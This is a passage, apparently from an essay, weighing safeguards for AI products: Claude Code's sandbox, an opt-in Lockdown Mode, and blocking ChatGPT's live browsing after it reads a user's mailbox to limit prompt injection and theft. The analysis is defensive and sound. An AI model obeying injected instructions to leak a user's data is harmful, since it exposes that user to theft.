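The sandbox is the strict safeguard most likely to become standard in Claude Code. It reduces interruptions, and Codex, another coding agent, already ships with one switched on. Anthropic would have to make it easier to allow the sites and tools a project needs, or users would turn it off.

A version of Lockdown Mode for everyone would probably have to switch on only in the chats that need it. Claude's restrictions on chats that use its Personal Finance feature already work this way. ChatGPT could similarly block live browsing for the rest of a chat after reading the user's mailbox. The user wouldn't have to know about prompt injection or decide whether she was a target. Those chats would be less convenient, but she could still look up a train timetable in another one.

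The case for Lockdown Mode would also be stronger if real thefts became more common, or if it became cheaper to search people's mailboxes for something to sell. At the current odds, most people have little reason to accept its restrictions all the time. If criminals started stealing from ChatGPT users in bulk, the restrictions could be worth accepting for millions of people who aren't prominent.
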